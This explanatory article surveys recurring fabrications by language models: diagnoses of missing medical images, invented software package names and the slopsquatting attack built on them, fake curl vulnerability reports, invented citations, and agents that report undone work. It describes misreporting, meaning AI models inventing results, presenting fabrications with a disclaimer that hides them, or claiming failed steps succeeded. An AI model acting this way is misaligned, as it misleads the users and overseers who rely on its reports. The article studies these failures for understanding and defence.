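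Claude gave a diagnosis for only six of the 36 combinations, but it did so often for two of them. One reply gave the diagnosis as "Sarcoidosis (suspected, based on demographics and classic pattern)".

Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always abstained, although Gemini 3 Pro had readily given diagnoses without an image in the earlier test. The newer version may be better at abstaining, but Vohra's form also asked whether an image was present, which the earlier prompt did not, and this could have encouraged abstention. Neither study ran both versions under the same conditions.

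### Measuring the change

Vohra compared each patient's results with the neutral prompt using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Call the distributions P and Q, and let M be their average, so that M(x) = (P(x) + Q(x))/2 for every outcome x. The divergence is then

JSD = ½ Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/M(x)) + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂(Q(x)/M(x)).

An outcome with zero probability in a distribution adds nothing to that distribution's sum. The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they share no outcomes.

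For Claude and the skin mole, the neutral prompt produced 100% refusals. The description of a 65-year-old white man produced 94% melanoma and 6% refusals. The average distribution is therefore 53% refusals and 47% melanoma, and the calculation runs as follows:

- For the neutral prompt, 1 × log₂(1/0.53) = 0.916.
- For the described patient, 0.94 × log₂(0.94/0.47) + 0.06 × log₂(0.06/0.53) = 0.940 − 0.189 = 0.751.
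- Half the sum of the two is about 0.834.

This was the largest divergence in the study, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.741 to 0.929. The whole difference comes from Claude answering instead of refusing, not from a change in its diagnosis, since it gave none under the neutral prompt.

GPT-5.4's highest score was lower, at 0.590, for the young Black man and woman with a missing chest X-ray. The neutral prompt produced 11 diagnoses in 100 replies, none of them sarcoidosis, while every diagnosis for the young Black man was sarcoidosis. If only the diagnoses are compared, without the refusals, the divergence is 1, the maximum. A higher overall score can therefore go with a smaller change in which disease the model names.

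The diagnoses would vary somewhat even if the patient stayed the same. Vohra paraphrased each model's most affected prompt in three ways, and the largest divergence between paraphrases was 0.079 for Claude, 0.043 for GPT-5.4 and 0.015 for Gemini. The effect of the patient description was about 10 times as large for Claude, 14 times for GPT-5.4 and 3 times for Gemini, though both of Gemini's figures were tiny.

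### "Skin mole" and "skin lesion"

Claude defaulted to melanoma for the 65-year-old white man, but when Vohra replaced "skin mole" with "skin lesion", Claude refused all 100 times. The same change hardly affected GPT-5.4, which diagnosed seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, for a 65-year-old brown woman in 62% of replies about a mole and 65% of replies about a lesion.

An answer can thus recur in 94 of 100 runs and across several paraphrases, yet disappear when one word changes. An auditor who tested Claude only with "skin lesion" would have concluded that it always abstains for this patient. GPT-5.4's default depended on the patient and the general type of image, so the choice of noun would have mattered much less.

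### Diagnoses that come with a disclaimer

In 62 of its 94 melanoma replies, Claude noted in its reasoning that the image was missing but still named the disease in the diagnosis field. Vohra calls these replies hedged mirages. One entry read "suspicious pigmented lesion concerning for melanoma, pending dermoscopy", as if only an examination with a skin microscope remained.

A hospital program that reads only the diagnosis field would record a suspected melanoma. An auditor who reads only the reasoning would count the same reply as a refusal, and so would miss about two thirds of the fabrications. The image-present field does not help, because Claude marked it as true in all 100 replies, including the six without a diagnosis. But none of GPT-5.4's 77 sarcoidosis replies for the young Black man mentioned the missing image.

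The form a model has to fill in may contribute to invented diagnoses. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking was more willing than its predecessors to invent answers about missing images, partly because some prompts imposed strict formats such as "Only output an integer". Such a format leaves no room to abstain. Vohra's form allowed an empty diagnosis, so a strict format can't fully explain the hedged mirages.

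*Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) reports a similar gap in a model that was given 60 questions from an Italian medical examination with a blank image. The model pointed out the blank image on 35 questions but abstained on only four to six. The questions also described the patient's case, so an answer was sometimes reasonable. How firmly the model held its answers did not indicate whether it had seen an image. When the researchers claimed that a consensus of others disagreed, it abandoned 94% of its diagnoses with the real image and 98% without it.

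### Stock patients in generated cases

The link between sarcoidosis and Black patients also appeared in GPT-4, an earlier model. In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) tested the opposite direction by naming a disease and asking for a typical patient. For each of 18 conditions, they ran ten prompts 100 times each and collected 1,000 short case descriptions. For sarcoidosis, 966 of the patients were Black, 835 were women and 810 were Black women. Among the cases that specified a gender, women made up 97% of patients with rheumatoid arthritis and 96% of those with multiple sclerosis.

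These cases show which patient GPT-4 tended to supply when the prompt didn't specify one, though they are not fabrications in the sense used here, because the user asked for an imaginary patient. Black people and women have a higher risk of sarcoidosis, and the other two diseases are more common in women, but GPT-4 exaggerated these differences.

It also described men with COVID-19 and colon cancer substantially more often than women, although both diseases affect men and women at similar rates. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* found that 90% of the heart failure patients GPT-4 described were men, although men make up about half of real patients. GPT-4o did somewhat better across the 15 conditions tested in that paper but still over-represented men in 73% of them.

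*Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated Zack's test with two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The share of at least one racial group differed from the US figure by more than 20 percentage points in 14 of 18 conditions for o3-mini and 16 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 12 for GPT-4 in the published data. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 did not receive identical prompts.

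The same kinds of patient kept recurring in the 36,000 new cases, but the text rarely repeated. Fewer than 0.1% of the pairs that Docking and colleagues compared were near-duplicates in wording.

### Stereotype or prevalence?

Vohra gives two explanations for the diagnoses in *Hearsay*. The model may have absorbed a stereotype from its training text, or it may be making a fair estimate from how common each disease is in each group. Melanoma is more common in older white men, and sarcoidosis in Black adults in the United States. Both explanations predict a shift in the same direction, so Vohra concludes that the data cannot distinguish between them.

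Higher prevalence in a group can justify giving a rare disease more weight for patients in that group without making it the best guess. Suppose a disease affects one in 1,000 people in one group and one in 5,000 in the rest of the population. Members of the group are five times as likely to have it, but 999 of every 1,000 don't. Sarcoidosis is rare in every group, and most moles are harmless even in older white men. People who have a scan are more likely to be ill than people in general, but probably not by enough to make sarcoidosis the most likely finding on a young Black adult's chest X-ray.

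The choice of disease, rather than the repetition itself, is evidence against a fair estimate, because a model that always named the most likely diagnosis would name it in every run.

Claude's results are even harder to explain by prevalence. Its melanoma rate fell from 94% for the older white man to 5% for a white woman of the same age, and to zero when the prompt said "lesion" instead of "mole". The real risk of melanoma does not differ that much between men and women, and it does not depend on the word used. Even a real difference in prevalence would not justify diagnosing a missing image. The description mainly affected whether Claude answered.

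The generated cases also reflect learned associations more than estimates of prevalence. Asking GPT-4 to consider a disease's demographic prevalence did not substantially change the demographics of its patients, and asking it to avoid bias led it to over-represent women and Black patients across all diseases. In 20 sampled cases, Docking and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning contained phrases such as "more prevalent in" but no figures. They suggest that models may default to a prototypical textbook patient instead of drawing a representative one. But these tests involved other models and a different task, and none of the researchers traced the associations to particular training texts.

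Racial differences do not appear in every medical task. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, includes a study that found no significant difference in GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy between racial and ethnic groups. A default probably matters less when a case supplies symptoms and test results than when the model has only the patient's age, sex and race. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could repeat Vohra's test with diseases whose typical patient in generated cases differs from the typical real patient. Heart failure would be a good candidate because nine in ten of the heart failure patients GPT-4 generated were men.

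## Which software packages do models invent again and again?

Researchers can compare invented package names as exact strings, which they cannot do with invented diagnoses. They can also check thousands of names automatically against software registries to see which exist.

### From an invented name to an installed program

Programmers build on packages, which are bundles of reusable code that other people have published. Python programmers mostly get theirs from a registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers from npm. Running "pip install" with a package's name downloads that package from PyPI, along with any others it needs, and "npm install" does the same for npm. Installing a package can run whatever code its author put in it.

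The install command for an invented package normally fails. But anyone with an email address can publish a package, and neither registry reviews first uploads. An attacker can ask a model many coding questions, note which packages it invents and publish malware under one of those names. The next programmer who gets that name from a model and installs the package will run the attacker's code. Churilov and others call this slopsquatting. It works only if models repeat the name, since a name produced once brings the attacker no victims. *Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) points out that checking whether a package exists no longer helps once an attacker has registered the name.

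*Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes Bar Lanyado's harmless test of the attack. He asked several models 2,500 coding questions, then published a package under a name they had repeatedly invented. It was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. Download counts include automated copying, so we can't tell from this figure how many people had followed a model's advice.

### The 2024 baseline

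For the original study, Spracklen and colleagues collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models. About half of the prompts were Stack Overflow questions. Llama 2 wrote the rest by turning descriptions of popular packages into programming tasks. The researchers collected the install commands in the replies and asked each model which packages it would need. They compared the package names with lists of every package on PyPI and npm.

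The models mentioned packages 2.23 million times, and 440,445 of these mentions (19.7%) were of packages that did not exist. The rate averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, and GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate at 3.59%. The models invented 205,474 distinct names, each of which appeared about twice on average.

Most of the invented names behind that average came back either every time the question was repeated or never. The researchers took 500 questions that had led to an invented package and asked each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. It came back more than once in 58% of cases, so by subtraction it came back exactly once in only about 3% and between two and nine times in about 15%.

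These percentages apply only to questions that had already produced an invented package name. The test also covered only Python and repeated each question word for word. An attacker's victim would probably phrase the request differently, and the experiment did not measure how many of the invented names would still appear.

Another of their results suggests that many invented names are among a model's most probable continuations. When the researchers restricted the models to their likeliest tokens, the rate of inventions rose slightly. If most of the names had come from unlucky draws, it should have fallen. (Unlucky draws do play some part, because temperatures above 1 raised the rate sharply.)

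Different models rarely invented the same name. Of the distinct names, 81% appeared in only one model's output, even though the test included several versions each of GPT, CodeLlama and DeepSeek.

### Five newer models

In April 2026, Churilov put the same questions to Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, once each, and collected 199,840 replies. The share of package mentions that were invented ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5, about the same as GPT-4 Turbo in the earlier study, to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model, had a rate of 4.80%, which was within the range of the commercial models. Open-weight models had previously been far behind.

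GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of invented packages per mention but the lowest per reply. Only 2.15% of its replies contained one, mainly because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the questions. The companies have since released stronger models, and the test did not cover coding agents that can look up a package before using it.

The five models invented 2,282 distinct names. All five invented the same 104, of which 88 were for PyPI and 16 for npm. These shared names were less than 5% of the total but accounted for 42% of the invented mentions (2,699 of 6,363). Some of this concentration is automatic, because a name invented by all five models must have at least five mentions. But the shared names averaged about 26 mentions each, compared with fewer than two for the others.

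An attacker could not use all of these names. PyPI prohibits some, and four of the npm names belong to an organisation that controls who can publish under them. Socket, a security company, judged that an outsider could register the other 12 npm names.

### How much do two models' inventions overlap?

Churilov measured the overlap between pairs of models with the Jaccard similarity. If A and B are the sets of names that two models invented, then

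J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is the number of names in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It is 0 when the sets have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical.

DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had the highest overlap. Together they invented 1,005 distinct names and shared 344 of them, so J = 344/1,005 = 0.342. The shared names make up a larger fraction of each model's own list. Because they appear on both lists, the combined length is 1,005 + 344 = 1,349 names. The lists therefore averaged about 675 names, and about half of an average list was shared.

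The mean overlap across all ten pairs of models was 0.219. The two Anthropic models had one of the lowest overlaps, at 0.176, so models from the same developer do not necessarily invent the same packages.

The questions probably contribute to the overlap, along with shared training data and similar naming habits, which Churilov's data can't tell apart. All five models answered the same questions, many of which came from descriptions of real packages. Two models could each build a plausible name from the words in a description and get the same one. The models did invent more packages on these questions than on those from Stack Overflow. Repeating the test with reworded questions would show how much of the agreement depends on the prompt.

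### How 127 shared names became 104

Churilov originally reported 127 shared names, but he had checked them against fixed package lists that were out of date by the time he ran the models. For the November 2026 version, he queried the live registries, using two methods for each registry in two rounds almost a day apart. He counted a name as absent only if both methods agreed in both rounds. He also checked when each existing package had first appeared, so that a name still counted as invented if someone had registered it after the model produced it.

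The recheck also showed that the stored data contained 139 shared names, not 127 as originally counted. The table shows why 35 of them dropped out.

| | PyPI | npm |
|---|---|---|
| Shared names in the stored data | 121 | 18 |
| Correct import of a real package | −26 | 0 |
| Package already existed | −3 | −2 |
| Error in extracting the name | −1 | 0 |
| Status unclear | −3 | 0 |
| Remaining | 88 | 16 |

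The models had written all 26 import lines correctly, but the earlier check wrongly counted the module names as missing packages. A Python package can have one name for installation and another for loading it in a program. For example, programmers install the machine-learning package scikit-learn but load it with "import sklearn".

These false positives were much more common among the shared names, where they made up 26 of 121 (21%), than among all the PyPI names that Churilov had originally counted as invented, where they made up 54 of 2,299 (about 2%). This makes sense, because models are most likely to agree on something they have all learned correctly. A name that several models produce may therefore be a correct answer that the checking method got wrong, rather than a shared invention.

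The corrections lowered every model's overall rate by about a fifth. Modules that come with a programming language can cause a similar error, because they need no installation and may not appear in a registry. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), counting these modules as invented packages would have raised the average Python rate of eight models from 24.7% to 32.3%. Churilov's earlier lists did not contain this error, but rates from different studies are comparable only if each study avoids it.

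### How often does anyone register the names?

Within about six months, 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or about 1%, had become real packages. Churilov had accidentally put the list of shared names online the day after disclosing it privately to PyPI's security team and Socket, so he could also test whether publicity mattered. Publication had no visible effect. One of the 104 published names became a package, compared with 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones. But the groups were too small for him to detect any rise smaller than one from 1% to about 10%.

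Researchers and defenders also reserve names, so a registration is not necessarily an attack. The one published name led to an empty package. Of the other 24, one contained malware, one was an empty reservation, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of the remaining 22.

The models also suggested at least 23 names of malicious packages that the registries had already removed. A model may be recalling these names rather than inventing them, but they are attractive to attackers either way.

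### What the names look like

Of the 104 shared names, 54 are one edit away from a registered package, meaning that adding, deleting or replacing a single character would give a real name. These 54 account for 58% of the mentions of shared names. A short invented name may be this close to a real one by chance, since PyPI has about 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million, so what looks like misremembering may be coincidence. Allowing two edits matches 81 of the 104 names, which is why Churilov no longer uses that threshold.

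In other cases, a model extends a naming convention too far. On npm, an organisation can own a prefix, called a scope, and publish its packages under it. Asked for code to monitor a program, Claude Haiku 4.5 loaded "@opentelemetry/auto", which does not exist, and then "@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node", which does. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended "@dbml/sql-to-dbml" for converting a database schema and linked to an npm page for it that does not exist. In both invented names, the model kept the scope and added a description of the task after the slash. Four of the shared names are in the scope of Ember, a web framework. Ember has modules with names like "@ember/service", but it supplies them only inside its main package.

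Confusing modules with packages is especially common in Rust, where packages are called crates. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* reports that 22% of the 48,494 crate references made by six models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, matched no known crate. Referring to a crate in Rust code does not install it, because the programmer has to list each crate in a separate file, so a reference to an invented crate usually just stops the program from building.

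About 45% of the invented crate names were names of modules, many of them from Rust's standard library. Different models agreed on these more than on other inventions, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.44 compared with 0.16. The researchers suggest that models carry over patterns from Python, which uses similar syntax for modules and packages, but they did not test this. Some of the agreement may also come from false positives. Five of the ten most frequent names consist of a real Rust type with the same stray letter in front, which looks more like an error in extracting the names than an invention.

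With the module names excluded, 41% of the invented references in Rust were within two edits of a real crate, and a third lacked a hyphen that the nearest real crate has. Of the Python names that Spracklen and colleagues analysed, only 13% were within two edits of a real package, and almost half were at least six edits away. The Rust researchers treat this as a difference between the languages. However, they counted every occurrence of a name, while Spracklen and colleagues counted each distinct name once, so a few frequently repeated near misses could account for part of the gap.

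Some names come from other programming languages. About 9% of the invented Python packages were real JavaScript packages, and 39% of the most frequent non-module names in Rust matched names from other languages or platforms. Only 0.17% of the names belonged to packages that had disappeared since the models were trained, though Spracklen and colleagues had expected many to have this origin. Researchers have only inferred the other origins. Churilov suspects, for instance, that tutorials often refer to a package by its module name or an informal one, but did not search training text for examples.

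### Invented flaws in real software

Models can also fabricate a whole document about software. Curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, has billions of installations. Its developers paid rewards for reports of security flaws from 2019, and some people asked chatbots to find a flaw and submitted whatever came back. Such a request assumes that a flaw exists, much as asking what an invented term means assumes that the term is real.

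Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, described two early examples in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* (2024). One came from a user of Bard, then Google's chatbot, and combined details of old flaws into a false claim that confidential code changes had leaked. The other was neatly written and proposed a fix for a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes more data to a section of memory than fits there. Stenberg read the code three times before asking where the overflow was, and eventually established that there wasn't one.

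By July 2025, AI-generated junk made up about 20% of the security reports submitted to curl, and only about 5% of all reports submitted that year had identified real vulnerabilities. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg lists 21 of the bad reports. Judging by their titles, six allege buffer overflows and five more allege other memory errors, such as using memory after releasing it. This is only weak evidence of a stock scenario, because Stenberg chose the examples to illustrate the problem and memory errors are also common among real flaws in C programs such as curl.

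The reports were more obviously alike in format. The slides for the February 2026 talk *Open Source Security in spite of AI* list excessive politeness, perfect English, capitalised titles, bullet points and great length. Brockmeier's (2026) account of the talk, *Open source security in spite of AI*, adds that every report claimed the flaw was critical. Curl paid up to $10,000 for critical flaws, so these claims may reflect what the users asked for as much as what the models tend to write.

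Stenberg also debunked a May 2025 report about HTTP/3, a protocol for web traffic. It had the parts of a professional report, including a description of the test setup, a demonstration of the attack and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. But the function named as the cause did not exist in curl, the crash did not happen, and the debugger session was made up, including its processor values. Like GPT-5's report on a missing chest X-ray, it presented invented details in a realistic format. Stenberg's October 2026 slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, list non-existent functions and impossible buffer overflows as typical of such reports. He does not say whether the same function names or debugger values appeared in more than one.

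These fabrications have now almost stopped. Curl ended its rewards on 1 February 2026, and the quality of reports improved sharply from March. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that 15–16% of reports described real vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as in 2024. By October, every recent report involved AI to some extent, but Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that made-up reports had been practically gone since spring and that many reports now included a working demonstration of the problem.

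Better models and tools are a likely reason, but the end of the rewards may also have discouraged careless submissions. On 4 February, with only a few days of data, Stenberg said that ending the rewards might not make much difference. AI tools still often misjudge ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities, as human reporters do.

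## What do invented references look like?

An academic reference has a stricter format than a bug report. It gives the authors, title, journal or conference, and year, usually with a volume and page range, and often an identifier such as a DOI, a permanent code that links to the paper online. *GhostCite* (2026), a large study of citation errors, describes references as rigid syntactic templates that language models easily imitate.

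### A hundred invented references from one conference

A well-documented collection of invented references comes from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. GPTZero, an AI-detection company, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers for references it could not find online or in academic databases. Its staff checked the results by hand and listed 100 invented references in 53 papers. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) gives each of these references a main category and an additional one.

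| Category | Meaning | Main | Additional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | No overlap with any real work | 66 | 1 |
| Partial corruption | A mixture of real and invented details | 27 | 3 |
| Hijacked identifier | A working identifier that leads to a different paper | 4 | 29 |
| Placeholder | An unfilled slot, such as "Firstname Lastname" | 2 | 4 |
| Semantic hallucination | An invented title that suits the field | 1 | 63 |

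Ansari assigned two categories to every reference, so his method guaranteed the result he stresses, that each reference combined more than one kind of failure. The label "total fabrication" is too strong, because the category includes references to real journals and conferences. Ansari did all the coding alone and acknowledges that the boundary between total fabrication and partial corruption can be unclear, so the split of 66 to 27 is rough.

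### Which slots hold real elements?

Invented references often name a real journal or conference. One NeurIPS paper cited "Deep learning techniques for avatar-based interaction in virtual environments" by John Smith and Jane Doe, supposedly from a 2021 issue of *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems*. The journal is real, but it has no such article. In other cases the journal is invented too. RealKM (2026) reports that South Africa's draft national AI policy cited some journals that do not exist and attributed articles to real journals that never published them.

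Even the volume and page numbers of an invented reference may match the supposed journal and date, according to Longreads' summary of *Nature*'s 2026 analysis with the screening company Grounded AI. A model can get the volume right from the journal and year, because many journals publish one volume a year and number them in order. Starting pages follow no such rule. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), which found 30 invented references in 14 computing-education papers, describes one that pointed to page 974 of a conference's 2023 proceedings, where no paper starts.

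The titles are usually invented, but they use the vocabulary of the field. Four of the references that Ansari quotes have titles consisting of a coined name, a colon and a description, such as "EST: Event spatio-temporal transformer for object recognition with event cameras". These titles share only a format, and real machine-learning papers often use it too.

The author slot varies more, and sometimes contains the names of real people who work on the subject. An editorial on higher education attributed an article on self-censorship to John Skrentny, a professor at the University of California, San Diego. He told Retraction Watch that he had never submitted an article to the journal named (*Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references*). One NeurIPS reference listed nine researchers who had written a paper together in 2020, but gave the wrong title, volume,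 issue and pages. Another cited a real paper on testing models' reasoning, but left out two of its authors, added someone who had not worked on it, and moved it from a 2024 conference to a 2023 one.

Other references have placeholders where the authors' names should be. One NeurIPS paper cited "Firstname Lastname and Others" and added that the web address or preprint number was "to be updated". The stock names John Smith and Jane Doe also appear, well beyond NeurIPS. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) searched reference lists for works supposedly written by both a J. Doe and a J. Smith, and reported more than 300 suspicious articles. A few may cite real people with those names, but this is still some of the best evidence that exactly the same invented detail recurs in papers by independent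 authors, although it covers only author names.

At least one invented reference has a known written source. *Education report calling for ethical AI use contains over 15 fake sources* describes a reference in the Education Accord, a Canadian report, that reportedly matches an example in a University of Victoria style guide. The guide warns that many of its examples are fictitious. A chatbot may have reproduced the example, but a person could also have copied it.

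The identifier in an invented reference can lead to no paper or to an unrelated one. The reader who searched for Doe and Smith listed nine invented DOIs from a single materials science article. Eight had much the same structure as the article's own DOI, with a publisher's prefix, an abbreviated journal name, a year and further digits, but none of the nine led to a paper. Ansari classified 33 of the 100 NeurIPS references as having working identifiers that lead to an unrelated paper. He considers this type the most insidious because anyone who clicks the link finds a real publication.

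Many of these links may work only by chance. Identifiers on arXiv, a preprint server popular in AI research, consist of the year, the month and a running number, so almost any number in the right range belongs to some paper. An invented DOI is more likely to fail because publishers do not use every possible code.

Models tend to do well on the parts of a reference that follow a rule, such as the volume number, and badly on arbitrary facts, such as who wrote which paper. Kalai and colleagues' account of pretraining would predict this.

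### Two audits of the scientific literature

The NeurIPS collection shows what invented references look like but not how common they are elsewhere. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers published since 2020. The papers came from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and from a 10% sample of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

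Their software looked up each title in two large databases and allowed for small differences in wording. GPT-4o-mini removed references to non-academic sources and corrected titles that the software had extracted badly, which left 1.54% of references unmatched. The researchers then searched for these on Google Scholar.

Some real references fail such a search because they contain errors or come from obscure journals. Zhao and colleagues therefore counted only the increase in unmatched references since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. By August 2025, the increase was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. They projected the remaining months with an exponential curve and estimated 146,932 non-existent references for 2025. As a check, students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each source. Zhao and colleagues report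 that the share that did not exist broadly agreed with their estimates.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published the other audit in *The Lancet*. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), they collected 125.6 million references from papers that PubMed Central made openly available between January 2023 and February 2026. They checked only the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier. According to an excerpt in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, they classed a reference as fabricated if it appeared in none of the databases they searched, and as an error if the work existed but the identifier was wrong.

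A detection system found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Three reviewers judged a sample of 500 entries without seeing the system's verdicts, and by their judgements 91% of the references it flagged were fabricated. The test did not measure how many fabrications the system missed.

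### Why the totals differ so much

The choice of papers explains less of the difference than one might expect. Zhao and colleagues included preprints, but 8,140 of the 12,738 invented references they estimated for August 2025 were in PubMed Central. These figures appear to be scaled up from the 10% sample. The PubMed Central figure for that one month is about twice what Topaz's team found there over more than three years.

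The main reason is probably that Topaz's team required each reference to have a PubMed identifier. PubMed assigns identifiers to publications that exist, so an invented reference should not normally have one. The requirement excluded 28.5 million references, and a reader who commented on Retraction Watch's report argues that these are likely to include the most blatant fabrications. The same reader suspects that the fabrications the team did find often got their identifiers by mistake, when software at the publisher or PubMed Central matched them to real papers.

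The totals also measure different things. Topaz's team counted individual references, while Zhao and colleagues estimated an excess, which could include anything else that made references harder to match after 2022. The 2025 total depends partly on extrapolation. Even if the monthly number stayed at its August level, the last four months would contribute more than a third of that total, and the exponential curve assumes growth.

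Zhao and colleagues' method checks only titles, so it misses any reference that pairs a real title with the wrong authors. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) includes references whose author lists differ substantially from the real ones.

Estimates from the *Nature* analysis also vary. According to *Nature*, as quoted by Retraction Watch, tens of thousands of publications from 2025 might include invalid references generated by AI. In a post on HN Showcase, Nick Morley of Grounded AI put the number of affected papers in the hundreds of thousands. His company also used ChatGPT to generate 20,000 papers to learn which citation errors are typical of AI.

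Neither audit can prove that a model wrote a particular reference. Practical Neurology notes that Topaz's team lists paper mills (businesses that sell fake research papers) and deliberate misconduct as possible causes alongside careless use of AI. Zhao and colleagues' evidence that AI is involved is statistical. The increase followed the release of ChatGPT, and papers whose style suggests AI assistance contain more unmatched references.

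Both audits also cover only published references. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they produced, a far higher share than the audits found. Authors presumably remove many invented references before publication. The ones that remain may be more plausible than those models typically invent, so the published record is a poor guide to how often models use placeholders such as Jane Doe.

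### Who gets credit for papers that do not exist?

An invented title has no real author, so the names a model attaches to it give some indication of which names it uses by default. Zhao and colleagues compared authors in invented references on arXiv with authors in real references from the same month and field. Those in invented references were 22.2% less likely to match anyone who had published on a similar subject. But those who did match had on average 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than the authors in real references.

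The share of male names was also 6.4 percentage points higher in the invented references, a relative increase of 7.6% according to Zhao and colleagues. These figures imply a rise from about 84% to 91%.

Real references already favour well-known scholars, and the invented ones favour them even more. This is probably because prominent names appear more often in training text alongside the vocabulary of their field, which makes the model more likely to produce them as authors. The researchers did not trace any of the names to training text, so this explanation is an inference. The result is also an average over many references, so it does not show that the model defaults to any particular scholar.

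The matching method may exaggerate how prolific the named authors are. Zhao and colleagues searched for every paper under a given name and kept those close in subject to the citing paper. An invented author with a common name could still match several real people in the same field, and their combined papers would look like the work of one prolific person.

Authors who cited non-existent papers had published much less before 2023 than comparable authors, and even their valid references favoured prominent researchers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models recommended many of those valid references, but inexperienced authors may also have cited famous researchers because they mainly knew those names.

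Invented author lists are also shorter than real ones, and they less often follow the convention, common in many sciences, of putting a senior researcher last. The gap in seniority between first and last authors was 12 percentage points smaller than in real references. So a model may name plausible people for a subject without reproducing how they would normally appear together.

### The same phantom paper in many reference lists

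In December 2025, the education researcher Ben Williamson, working as a journal editor, received a manuscript that cited an article he had never written. The citation listed him as the author of "Education governance and datafication", published in the *European Educational Research Journal* in 2021. He had published in that journal and worked on education, governance and datafication. Williamson (2026) recounts in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* that a web search then turned up the same title in a different journal, dated 2022, with Nelli Piattoeva as his co-author. He and Piattoeva have written together, but they did not write this paper.

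The two versions of the invented reference had the same title and first author but a different journal, year, volume and pages. A search by title would connect them, but an audit for identical references would treat them as two unrelated inventions.

*Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) reports that the phantom paper had since gathered 43 citations on Google Scholar. When Google Scholar cannot match a reference to any document, it may create an entry from the reference alone, labeled "[CITATION]". Some of these entries are for real works, such as books that are not online, but an invented paper can also get an entry and collect citations as real papers do. An author who sees familiar names and a respectable citation count may cite the paper without trying to read it, which raises the count further.

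Chatbots can also mistake an invented paper for a real one. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper, it replied that the paper existed and pointed to a web page that only cited it. The paid version sometimes identified the paper as fake, but its answers varied with the prompt.

The 43 citations therefore may not be 43 separate inventions. Many authors may have copied the reference from each other or from Google Scholar. A model may not have been the first to produce it, because Tay found citing papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. However, those papers came from poor-quality sources, and he doubts their dates.

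Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models* summarises a study of one phantom reference. The study concludes that such references are predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. It drew on 137 papers and found duplicates in nearly 30% of cases. It also examined ten AI-generated essays on datafication and school governance. In these essays, 9.2% of the references were invented, and one of the invented references exactly matched the most common version of the phantom.

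This match is the closest evidence that a model itself repeats the phantom, without an author copying it. But by then the reference was widely available online, and a chatbot with web access could have found it. Tay thinks models are unlikely to have learned such phantoms in training, because each one makes up a tiny fraction of the text, though he knows of no study that tests this. A model might also produce the reference without having seen it, since Williamson is an obvious author for a paper on these subjects and the title is little more than a list of them.

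One of the NeurIPS references, to a supposed 2022 paper on estimating depth from images, raises the same problem. It had already appeared, with identical details, in an early version of someone else's preprint, whose authors later corrected it. Ansari infers that a model learned the false reference from the preprint during training. But he examined no training data, and the NeurIPS authors or a search tool could have copied the reference directly.

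The audit by Zhao and colleagues would miss invented references that are cited this often. To avoid counting obscure but genuine works as invented, they treated an unmatched title as real if Google Scholar listed at least three citations to it. "Education governance and datafication" has 43, so it would be counted as real.

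## What do models invent when they report work they have not done?

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code interpreter or a web browser. When it finishes, it usually writes a report on what it did and found. If a step failed or was impossible, the agent may report it as done and make up the results. Anyone can search for a suspicious reference, but checking a report like this requires the original files and a log of the agent's actions.

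### Tasks with no honest way to finish

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave agents 33 research tasks, three for each of 11 kinds of misconduct. The tasks were designed so that an honest agent would have to admit failure. One requires an analysis by a particular commercial model but provides no access key. Another asks for a complete laboratory procedure based on notes with missing steps.

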